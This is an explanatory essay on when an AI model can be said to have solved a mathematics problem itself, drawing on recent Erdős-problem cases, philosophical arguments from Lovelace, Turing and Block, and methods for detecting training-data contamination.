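# What counts as an AI system solving a problem itself when all its knowledge was learned

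## Why a trained model needs a baseline for "solved it itself"

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text. It gets its knowledge from training, first on a vast body of human writing and then on its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Such models now produce correct proofs of mathematical statements that no one had proved before. Whether a model solved such a problem itself or passed on something it had learned depends on how much a solver may know beforehand. A *baseline* is the knowledge and help that a solver may use and still count as having solved the problem itself. People who disagree about whether a model *originated* a solution, meaning that it produced the solution itself rather than received it, are usually assuming different baselines.

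A case from January 2026 shows the disagreement. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts in Britain, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro a question about when certain numbers divide others. It is number 728 on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model wrote a proof, a second AI system confirmed the logic, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) nobody could find an earlier proof. The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?* collected different conclusions about the result. Barreto and Price believed that AI had now shown it could do academic research. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, pointed out that the methods were widely known, and likened the system to "a really clever student who has memorised everything for the test". Bloom took a position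 between these two. He would have told a graduate student with the same proof to send it to a journal, but he had seen no evidence that AI could generate ideas that humans couldn't.

None of them doubted the proof. Each applied a different standard to much the same facts about problem 728, so more facts would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

### How training and run time contribute to an answer

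A language model is a network of simple computing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts these weights. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining as running billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months to produce a "base model". For text, the model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this needs no human labelling because each token in a document is the correct answer for what follows the tokens before it. By predicting the text of many proofs, a model learns facts and phrasing, and also something of how proofs proceed.

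Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so the model can practise on a huge scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives a simple picture of how the two stages fit together. The base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code, which enabled it to write plausible candidate solutions. Reinforcement learning then selected the good candidates and strengthened the tendencies that produced them.

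Researchers disagree about how much the second stage adds, and the answer affects questions of credit. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it, then gave the base model 64 tries at each. Single tries succeeded 23.5% of the time, and the base model solved all 29 problems within 64 tries. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's reply could bring its performance close to that of the version with reinforcement learning, and traced the effect to associations in the training text. In contrast, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced real gains in ability on artificial tasks, though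 only on tasks slightly harder than those in the model's pretraining.

The experiment on the 29 problems shows that the base model already had some tendency to write a correct solution. It doesn't show that the solutions were in the pretraining text, because a model can have that tendency for a sum it has never seen. A model also learns by practising on attempts it wrote itself. So "everything it knows, it learned" covers both what the model learned from human writing and what it found by trial and error, and it's not obvious that a definition of originating should treat the two alike.

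Run time is when a trained model works on a given problem. Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In these steps they can break the problem into parts, try an approach and abandon it. The weights normally stay fixed during this work, but the model can still reach a result that they do not contain in finished form, much as a person can multiply two large numbers without having memorised the product.

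### Where the solution came from

A finished solution can reach a model's output from outside by three routes: its weights, the prompt and its tools.

Training may have left the solution in the weights. *SoK*, a survey of memorisation by Hartmann, Suri and Bindschaedler (2023), reports that models can retain information that occurs in only a few documents. It says they memorise ideas and algorithms as well as exact wording, so a model may have memorised a proof even if it words it differently. This is hard to rule out afterwards. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a model's proof for Erdős problem 333, believing it to be the first fully autonomous solution of its kind. A few hours later, Quanta Magazine recounts, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The model may have absorbed that paper in training, or it may have worked out the answer afresh.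 The evidence was a little clearer for problem 281, which GPT-5.2 Pro proved before earlier proofs turned up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao compared the proofs and judged the new one "rather different". That counts against word-for-word recall, but it doesn't exclude the subtler influence that The Decoder also mentions.

The prompt can also contain part of a solution. When the model's proof for problem 728 did not quite do what they wanted, Barreto and Price prompted it to try a different approach. They had also learned that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Suggesting a different approach may supply some of the mathematics, but even false encouragement, which supplies none, changes what the model finds.

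Tools are the remaining way a solution can come from outside the model, since many systems can search the web while they work. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post because the solutions were already in published papers. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found lost solutions to nine more. Bloom thought this was useful, and said he would never have found one of the papers, which was in German, on his own. But the model did not originate any of those proofs.

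In the spring of 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, in a chat that is now public. A commenter reproduced the prompt in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. It included an instruction not to search the internet and a warning that the proof might need creative elements, but no mathematics beyond the problem. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. If it followed the instruction not to search, the proof must have come from its weights, from its computation on the problem during those 80 minutes, or from both.

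A model usually reaches an answer by a mixture of routes, so telling the routes apart does not settle who deserves the credit. Every step of run-time computation uses the weights, and everything in the weights came from training. In May 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalled that people could at first laugh off AI "solutions" because so many were answers already in the literature. But he also reports in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that a model had since given him a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour "with no serious mathematical input from me". Once the clear cases of retrieval are set aside, the question is how much of what it has learned a model may use and still count as having solved the problem itself.

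### The dilemma

Let K be everything a solver has available at the start: what it has learned, what the prompt contains and what its tools can fetch. A baseline B is a part of K that the solver may use freely. The solver originates a solution if it reaches it without using anything in K outside B.

If B is empty, so that using any learned material disqualifies a solution, then no model has ever solved a problem itself. Neither has any educated person, because even reading a problem takes a language that somebody taught them. One can accept this for machines, in the tradition of Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer originates nothing (which Alan Turing disputed), but then one must explain why schooling doesn't count against humans. The comparison with humans came up after an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane, in May 2026. The Mathematical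 Association of America (MAA) observed in a column that the model was working with ideas that mathematicians had already explored and written about. It credited the model with a willingness to suppose that Erdős was wrong and to push known approaches until one gave a counterexample. It said a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity".

Now suppose that B is the whole of K. A model that types out a stored proof has used nothing outside B, so it counts as having solved the problem. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an extreme case of this kind of recitation. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is finite, but Block roughly estimated that it would contain 10 to the power 1,500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The machine stores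 this list. At each turn, it finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types the next line. It would answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block held that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Nobody could build the machine, but Block needed only a possible case in which sensible answers come from memory alone.

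Block foresaw the objection that this proves too much, because one could say of any machine that its intelligence belongs to its makers. He replied that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as we have ours although our parents did much to produce it. This resolves the dilemma, or at least starts to. A solver can use what it has learned and still count as solving the problem itself, unless someone else already did the particular piece of thinking it presents. Block leaves open how large that piece has to be. A stored proof is clearly large enough to disqualify a solver and the rules of arithmetic are clearly not, but the methods behind problem 728, which were widely known but had not been applied to it, fall somewhere between.

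Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion about intelligence in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. But credit for a solution does not depend on who is right, as another of Block's examples shows. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are excellent, but he originated none of them. A stronger player might have found the same moves by thinking, and the score sheet would be identical. Similarly, a correct proof does not by itself show whether whoever produced it worked it out or copied it.

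Whether real language models resemble Block's machine is an empirical question. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) took the resemblance as a null hypothesis, the assumption one keeps until evidence overturns it. They found that the models' abilities challenge many traditional criticisms, and that only careful study of the learning process and internal mechanisms could settle the question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a looser version, in which a model draws at random from a table it built by observing which tokens occur together. Memorisation tests try to detect recitation case by case, and a model may well recite one proof and work out the next.

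### Understanding a proof and finding it

In his remark about the clever student, Tao also complained that the system lacked "a deep understanding of the concept". This is a different criticism from saying that it used known methods. A student whose teacher has taken her through a proof can explain it, defend each step and adapt it to a similar problem, even though she didn't find it herself. Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas in them were not his. He still seems to understand those ideas rather well, since he digests what the model gives him and turns it into proofs that are, by his account, simpler and more general than ChatGPT's.

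A model can also find a new proof and explain it badly. The model's proof for problem 1196 took a route that no one had tried on such questions, using a formula well known in related parts of mathematics. Yet in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had worked on the problem, said that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Bad exposition is weak evidence of bad understanding. But even if a model found a proof by luck and explained it badly, that would not make the proof someone else's. Testing whether a model can explain its answer therefore doesn't settle where the answer came from.

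There are six main proposals for where to draw the line. Some mark off a part of K, and the rest depend on how the solver compares with others or how it reached the answer.

| Baseline | When a model has originated a solution |
|---|---|
| None is possible | Never, because all it has comes from its makers and its data |
| Absence from the training data | When its training data did not contain the solution |
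| No help | When nobody gave it a hint or a partial solution at run time |
| A new idea | When the solution contains an idea that nobody had had before |
| Peers with the same knowledge | When others who knew as much could not have done it |
| The model's own reasoning | When its reasoning about the problem, rather than recall, produced the solution |

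## The view that a trained model originates nothing

By the strictest standard, a system solves a problem itself only if it uses nothing it has learned. On this view, a model's solutions always belong to other people, either the programmers who designed the system or the people who wrote the text it learned from. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) attributes to Ada Lovelace the position that if a machine's output seems creative, the person who made the machine deserves the credit.

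The case for this view is better than it may sound. Before training, a model's weights are random numbers and it can't write a sentence. Everything that later enables it to write a proof comes from people, who designed the network, wrote the text and decided which attempts to reward. If the whole ability came from people, whatever it produces seems to have come from them too. The view also avoids the difficulty of searching the training data or judging how new an idea is. But it depends on inferring "every solution came from data" from "all its competence came from data", and that inference is weaker than it looks.

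### Lovelace's note and Turing's reply

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer controlled by punched cards that Charles Babbage had designed but nobody had built. In 1843 she published a translation of an article about it, with long notes of her own (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). In Note G, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it can follow mathematical analysis but can't anticipate any mathematical truths.

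Lovelace thought the engine could produce answers that nobody already had. In Note F she says it could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, provided we know the series of operations. Her example is the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for it, and only 101 of their results agreed exactly in sign and size. The engine would have removed the errors of calculation. In Note G she also explains how 25 operation cards could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in analysis, one after another without end. The cards hold a procedure for getting each number from the earlier ones, so the engine would eventually print numbers that no one had ever seen. She would still have denied that it originated them, because people had supplied the procedure.

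Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered several versions of Lovelace's objection. He responded to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking how anyone could be sure that his own original work was more than "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching" or the application of familiar rules. Another version was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

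The reply about surprise is the weaker of the two, since a surprise may show only that the observer didn't think hard enough. Turing expected critics to say something like this. His stronger reply is that people wrongly assume a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. Anyone who assumes this will see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences from data and general principles", even though a great deal of mathematics consists of that work.

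Later in the paper Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, which would make Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do look strange. Today's models fit this description fairly well. Nobody knew how to order a model to prove Erdős problem 1196, and Price's prompt contained no mathematics beyond the problem. So her claim, read literally, is no longer true of machines, and anyone who still says they originate nothing needs a different reason.

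### Parrots and structural limits

The usual modern reason is that the training data has taken over the programmer's role, so a model fitted to text can only give back what the text contains. The slogan for this view is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) says the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique that covered the scale of the models, the sources of their data, the harms of human-like text, and the idea that models stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes how the phrase then became a popular way of thinking about generative AI, which people apply even to systems very unlike those of 2021. The view is close to Lovelace's objection, which *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) paraphrases as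 saying that machines "just parrot back what we tell them to do".

Taken literally, the claim about text is false. A language model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Standard models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing, including texts nobody has written. Lin adds that most outputs are recombinations of patterns from many sources, not copies. Most unwritten texts are nonsense, so it matters whether a model favours correct ones over the rest, and we can't determine that from the training objective alone. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that models that write out their reasoning also differ from parrots by gaining information from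 their own utterances, as each step they write becomes input for the next.

A more careful version says that models can go a little beyond their data, but only within a fixed boundary. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, place a task beyond the boundary if it meets any of three conditions:

- it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data;
- it requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not encode;
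- it requires information from after the training data ends.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains all of them and the straight line between any two points in the region. On a number line, the hull of 2 and 10 is everything from 2 to 10.

Kimuya and colleagues tested the idea on an electrical circuit with diodes, under short-circuit conditions that textbooks rarely cover. They had a model write scripts to generate measurements, first from the basic circuit values and then from the full experimental procedure, and compared the results with real measurements. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, so the readings never fit a formula perfectly. The experimental data differed from the formula by about 0.006 ohms on average, while the generated data differed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is practically zero. Even with the full procedure, the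 generated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves simply, so they left out the behaviour that made the experiment interesting. The researchers conclude that the limit is structural and that better prompting will not remove it.

This is decent evidence that a model's invented measurements can be badly wrong, but much weaker evidence about solving problems. Nobody can fully work out an instrument's readings from a description of it, and the comparison includes no data that a person made up from the same description. A mathematical problem is different because its statement and the known mathematics may contain everything needed to solve it. The third condition would also apply to any scientist who had missed the latest news.

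Even if models can't leave the convex hull, they might still originate something. The number 7 lies in the hull of 2 and 10 but is neither of them. Similarly, a model confined to the hull could write a proof that was not in its data. It is also unclear whether a given proof lies inside the hull, because that depends on how we represent proofs as points.

### The Lovelace Test

Some critics of Turing wanted a way to tell when a machine had originated something after all. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argued that Turing's own test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, encourages builders to use tricks. Their alternative looks at how the output relates to the human who designed the system. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates it, an agent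 passes the Lovelace Test with a particular output if:

1. the agent produced the output;
2. the output came from processes that the agent can repeat, and was not a fluke such as a hardware error;
3. the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

The second condition excludes accidents. The third is meant to exclude cases where people knew how to make the machine produce the result. Selmer Bringsjord gave an example in an interview with the engineer Robert Marks, part of which appears in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). If a programmer has typed in a sonnet and the machine prints it at a suitable moment, the machine fails the third condition, because its developers know exactly what happened.

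This rule is reasonable for hand-written programs but doesn't work for trained models. Developers write the training procedure, not the weights, and American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) calls what training produces "a bit of a mystery to engineers". Suppose a model has memorised a proof from a 1977 paper and recites it. It can do this whenever someone asks, so the output isn't a fluke, and its developers probably can't trace how billions of weights produced those words. The recited proof therefore passes the test, although the model did none of the thinking. If researchers later learned to trace the computation, the same proof from the same model would fail, because the test measures how well people understand the model.

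If a looser explanation counts, such as "it learned this from its data", then no system passes. Riedl reports the criticism that anyone able to build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time, and that this holds even for learning systems because one can work out what data they would have needed. So a trained model passes with almost anything it writes or with nothing, depending on how detailed an explanation has to be.

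In another part of the interview, also in Mind Matters, Bringsjord conceded that black-box systems satisfy the condition about developers. He wanted to replace the developers with an ideal observer who has total command of everything that went into the system. If even this observer can't account for the output, he said, we have something astonishing. He drew a comparison with neuroscience, where nobody can explain how John Updike's brain produced a page of a novel. But neuroscientists aren't ideal observers, and someone with total command of everything in Updike's brain might be able to explain the page, in which case Updike would fail the test too. Bringsjord can resist this conclusion, since he has co-written a book defending "uncomputable cognition", but his argument would then rest on that theory and the test would add little.

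Bringsjord also excluded tasks that are simple in principle. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, did not count for him because a perfect way of playing exists and people could find it with enough time and energy. Solving a problem, he said, is "not genuine origination". By this standard, no mathematician has ever originated a proof, because if a statement follows from a fixed set of axioms, a simple program can find a proof by listing every string of symbols from the shortest upwards and checking each one. The program might need longer than the age of the universe, but Bringsjord disregards the time needed in the case of Go.

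A good novel would impress him, provided someone had checked that the machine contained no pre-stored novel or passages. This precaution is sensible and quite different from asking whether the developers are baffled.

Riedl's revision, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and any number of constraints on it, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The agent passes if the evaluator accepts the result as a valid work of that type that meets the constraints, whatever its artistic merit. To compare systems, evaluators add one constraint at a time and record the number at which each system first fails. A system's score is the average of these numbers. Unusual combinations of constraints make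 a stored answer unlikely, so they guard against recitation better than the designers' inability to explain the output did. However, the test was not meant to settle who deserves credit for a proof, and it sets no passing threshold for the overall score.

### From learned abilities to learned solutions

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is a simpler case, and it is enough to test the step from competence to solutions. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make about four quadrillion pairs. Even if each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's training text had been a complete multiplication, the text would have covered fewer than one pair in 250. Two eight-digit numbers picked at random have therefore almost certainly never appeared together in it.

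Long multiplication turns such a pair into 64 single-digit products, all from a table that children learn by heart, followed by a series of additions. A model that writes out these steps correctly ends with a number that was not in its training data, although everything it used to get there was. All of a solver's competence can therefore come from data without every solution coming from data. (Whether a particular model has learned the procedure or some patchwork of shortcuts is a matter for experiments on unseen combinations.)

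The product was at most implicit in the data, in the sense that the rules of arithmetic determine it. Axioms determine their theorems in the same sense, and we don't say that whoever wrote down the axioms had already proved the theorems. Turing's remark about the consequences of a fact applies here.

A fairer objection is that multiplication isn't much of an achievement. The model learned the whole procedure, and following it takes no ideas. Lovelace could have accepted the example, since the engine she described was to do arithmetic "upon any numbers whatever". So the example refutes the claim that models only return what their data contains, but it leaves open whether they can do more than follow procedures. In a research problem, nobody has supplied the full procedure. The solver has to decide which known methods to try and how to combine them, and people disagree about whether that counts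 as originating anything.

It is also unclear who should get the credit instead of the model. A programmer thought of each pun that Block's machine produces. But OpenAI's programmers had not thought of the proof of problem 1196, and as far as anyone knows, neither had the people who wrote the text that the model learned from. If those people originated the proof together without knowing it, then the people who wrote a student's textbooks also originated her thesis.

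Some systems do not learn from human examples. Lin notes that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, used no human games, so only the programmers are left to credit. Marks would accept that conclusion. He writes in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that programs' answers can be surprising but "always result from their programming". The programming is one cause of those answers. But causing something to find a solution isn't the same as finding it, and people can build a Go program without being able to find its moves themselves.

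The people who wrote the training text may still deserve some credit. Lin thinks that copying an argument's structure or methods without credit is a more common failing than copying its words. A model that uses somebody's method ought to cite it. Mathematicians often cite the methods they use, and this doesn't make a method's inventor the author of the new theorem.

### People learned everything too

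Turing's question about the seed planted by teaching led to what can be called the parity argument. People also get their abilities from elsewhere, including their genes, their teachers and the books they read. If that stops a model from originating anything, it stops people as well. One can accept that nobody originates anything, but then the word "originate" no longer distinguishes Andrew Wiles from someone who photocopied his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To hold that people originate things and models don't, one has to find a relevant difference between them.

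The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends Turing on the grounds that biology and inheritance arguably constrain people in the same way that programs constrain computers. It adds that people originate something almost every time they have a conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. The entry left open whether computers could do the same. Chatbots now do, so anyone who accepts this modest standard has to accept that models originate things too.

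The parity argument shows only that a solver isn't disqualified just because it learned its abilities. It doesn't show that any model has originated a solution, and a model that recites a proof gets no more credit than a pupil who recites one. It also doesn't show that people and models are alike in other respects, and critics have pointed to several differences.

One difference between people and models is that people have bodies. Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2026), in *Advances in Art*, call the limits of machines structural, and say that judging what matters in a mass of data takes an embodied point of view with a history behind it. This has some force for art if part of a work's value is that it expresses somebody's life. On education, Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that teaching needs only some means of communication in both directions. A body does give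 a person knowledge that didn't come from other people's writing, and this may help with some problems. But a proof about whole numbers doesn't depend on whether its author has a body, so lacking one is not by itself a reason to say that the proof came from someone else.

People also choose the problems. Price chose problem 1196, as Erdős had long before. Finding a good question is an achievement, perhaps a greater one than answering it, and the model deserves no credit for that. But when a student solves a problem that a supervisor set, we don't usually conclude that the supervisor solved it. Who chose the problem matters for judging the model's initiative and its share of the whole research, but not for deciding who found the solution.

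The amount of training data is a more serious difference between people and models. Someone who took in 50,000 words a day for twenty years would take in 365 million words, and DeepSeek's base model was trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. Small models can also be slow to pick up a new idea. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) reports that models the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, did not discover zero unaided but improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. If intelligence is partly the ability to learn from little data, people are well ahead of models in that respect.

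But that point is about learning, and a scholar who has read ten times as much as her colleagues still gets credit for her theorems. The quantity of data does affect whether we should believe that a model originated a particular solution. The more text it was trained on, the more likely it is that the text contained the solution or something very close to it, and the harder that is to check.

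## The view that the solution must be absent from the training data

One simple baseline is that a model solved a problem itself if its training data did not contain the solution, since it could not have reproduced that solution from memory. The model may use everything else it has learned, including definitions, known theorems and the methods of earlier proofs.

The view has several advantages. It fits Block's answer to the dilemma, since it withholds credit only where somebody else had already done the particular piece of thinking. People can apply it without understanding what goes on inside the model. Examiners rely on the same idea when they write new questions each year. In June 2026, Nature described a mathematics test for AI as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

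The definition covers only what is in the weights, so anyone applying it has to check the prompt and the tools separately. Defining "the solution" is harder.

### Five kinds of overlap

Under this definition, a model originated a solution if nothing in its training data matches that solution. Whether the model qualifies depends on what counts as a match.

Take a small problem: show that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. The solution is to write n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6. Training data could overlap with this solution in at least five ways:

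- **The same text.** A web page contains the proof word for word.
- **A paraphrase or translation.** A German textbook proves the same statement, with k in place of n and the steps in another order.
- **The same argument for a differently worded problem.** A puzzle book asks why a whole number and its cube always leave the same remainder when you divide them by 6. Two numbers leave the same remainder exactly when their difference is a multiple of 6, so the puzzle has the same answer.
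- **A more general theorem.** A textbook proves that the product of any k consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 1 × 2 × … × k. With k = 3 this gives 6, and the solver only has to notice the factorisation.
- **A method that needs routine adaptation.** A page shows that n² + n is always even by writing it as n × (n + 1). The solver has to factorise a cubic instead, and deal with 3 as well as 2.

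If a solution counts as present in the training data only when the same text appears there, a model that translates a German proof from that data into English has solved the problem itself, which is absurd. If it also counts as present when the data contains a method that can be adapted, hardly anyone has ever solved a problem, because nearly every proof adapts earlier methods. A defender of the definition has to draw the line somewhere between the two.

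### How people look for overlap

AI developers try to keep benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, out of the training data, mostly by looking for matching word sequences. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an openly available training set, sets out a typical procedure. The developers convert the test questions to lower case, split them into tokens and drop common words such as "the". They then list every run of 13 tokens, leaving out exam instructions and other boilerplate, and scan the training documents for any of these runs.

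This works well for finding copies. *FLUX* (2026) reports a similar screening of about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks, which flagged 243. It describes the remaining documents as "contamination-free", but the search could only detect exact and near-exact wording. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), such a filter can miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and training text written by other models. It would also miss the German proof in the example and the puzzle about remainders.

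Softer searches find more. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that also accepts near matches in wording, and lists 36 benchmark items that only the soft search flagged. Another approach uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

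similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to search the published training data of Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates* of test items. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This covers paraphrases, disguised versions and more general problems. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and had another language model judge the closest matches.

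Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. The Olmo developers had already filtered their data. The researchers ran several companies' published filters on the duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

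Embedding search can also give a high score to two passages that are merely about the same topic, and even above 0.8 only 60–85% of the matches were duplicates. The judge also missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labelled as "subsets" rather than as equivalent. These results come from programming exercises, where a restatement tends to look like the original. A theorem from another branch of mathematics might share no vocabulary with the problem, and an embedding could easily place the two far apart.

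Experts can recognise a known argument presented in a different form, or see that an old theorem settles a new question. However, they are slow, and they search the published literature, which is not the same as the training data. The table shows roughly what each method can do.

| What the training data contains | Matching word sequences | Embedding similarity | Expert literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
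| The same text | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if it is in print and the expert knows where to look |
| A paraphrase or translation | Usually misses it | Usually finds it | As above |
| The same argument for a differently worded problem | Misses it | Finds some cases | Finds some cases, often late |
| A more general theorem | Misses it | Finds some cases | Often finds it, if the expert knows the field |
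| A method that needs routine adaptation | Misses it | Can't tell it from a shared topic | Recognises it, but has to judge whether it counts |

### Erdős problems that someone had already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil mistakenly credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems because of a misunderstanding about the word "open". Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On Bloom's website, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. This is weak evidence that no solution exists, and even weaker evidence that none is in the model's training data, which contains far more text than any mathematician has read.

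Problem 397 is a subtler case. It concerns the central binomial coefficients C(n), which count the ways of choosing n things from 2n, so that C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. The question is whether there are only finitely many ways for one product of such numbers to equal another when all the n's are different. There are infinitely many, because for every whole number k from 3 upwards

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

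When k is 3, for example, C(3) × C(4) × C(50) equals C(2) × C(6) × C(49). The identity is hard to find but takes only a few lines of algebra to check, since C(x) divided by C(x − 1) is 2(2x − 1)/x.

Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, found this identity in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later produced the same one. People then noticed that essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One user of the forum where the question is posted had called it "too easy". The systems may have given the same identity because they learned it from that forum, or because it is the easiest one to find.

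The account of problem 397 comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, who ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open at the time. Aletheia includes a component that checks its own proofs, and 212 of its answers passed. Human mathematicians then graded them:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
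| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely grade (12 were ambiguous) | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Fifty of the correct answers addressed a misreading or a faulty statement of the problem, which often made it trivial. Of the other 13, five seemed to be new, though three of those answered only part of a problem. The remaining eight were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution to five of these problems. For the other three, including problem 397, it wrote a proof, and people later found an earlier one.

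The experts found it easier to check the proofs than to find out whether anyone had already published them. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as people looked harder. Feng and colleagues call their own classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They find it highly plausible that people had also discovered the remaining solutions, perhaps as special cases of general theorems, but had not thought them worth publishing. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with computer-checked proofs, but such checks show only that a proof is correct, not that it is new.

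Feng and colleagues searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning on the three rediscovered problems to check that it had not looked up the earlier solutions. The search ruled out retrieval at run time, but Aletheia could still have learned the solutions in training. They called this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting it and without leaving a record that it has done so.

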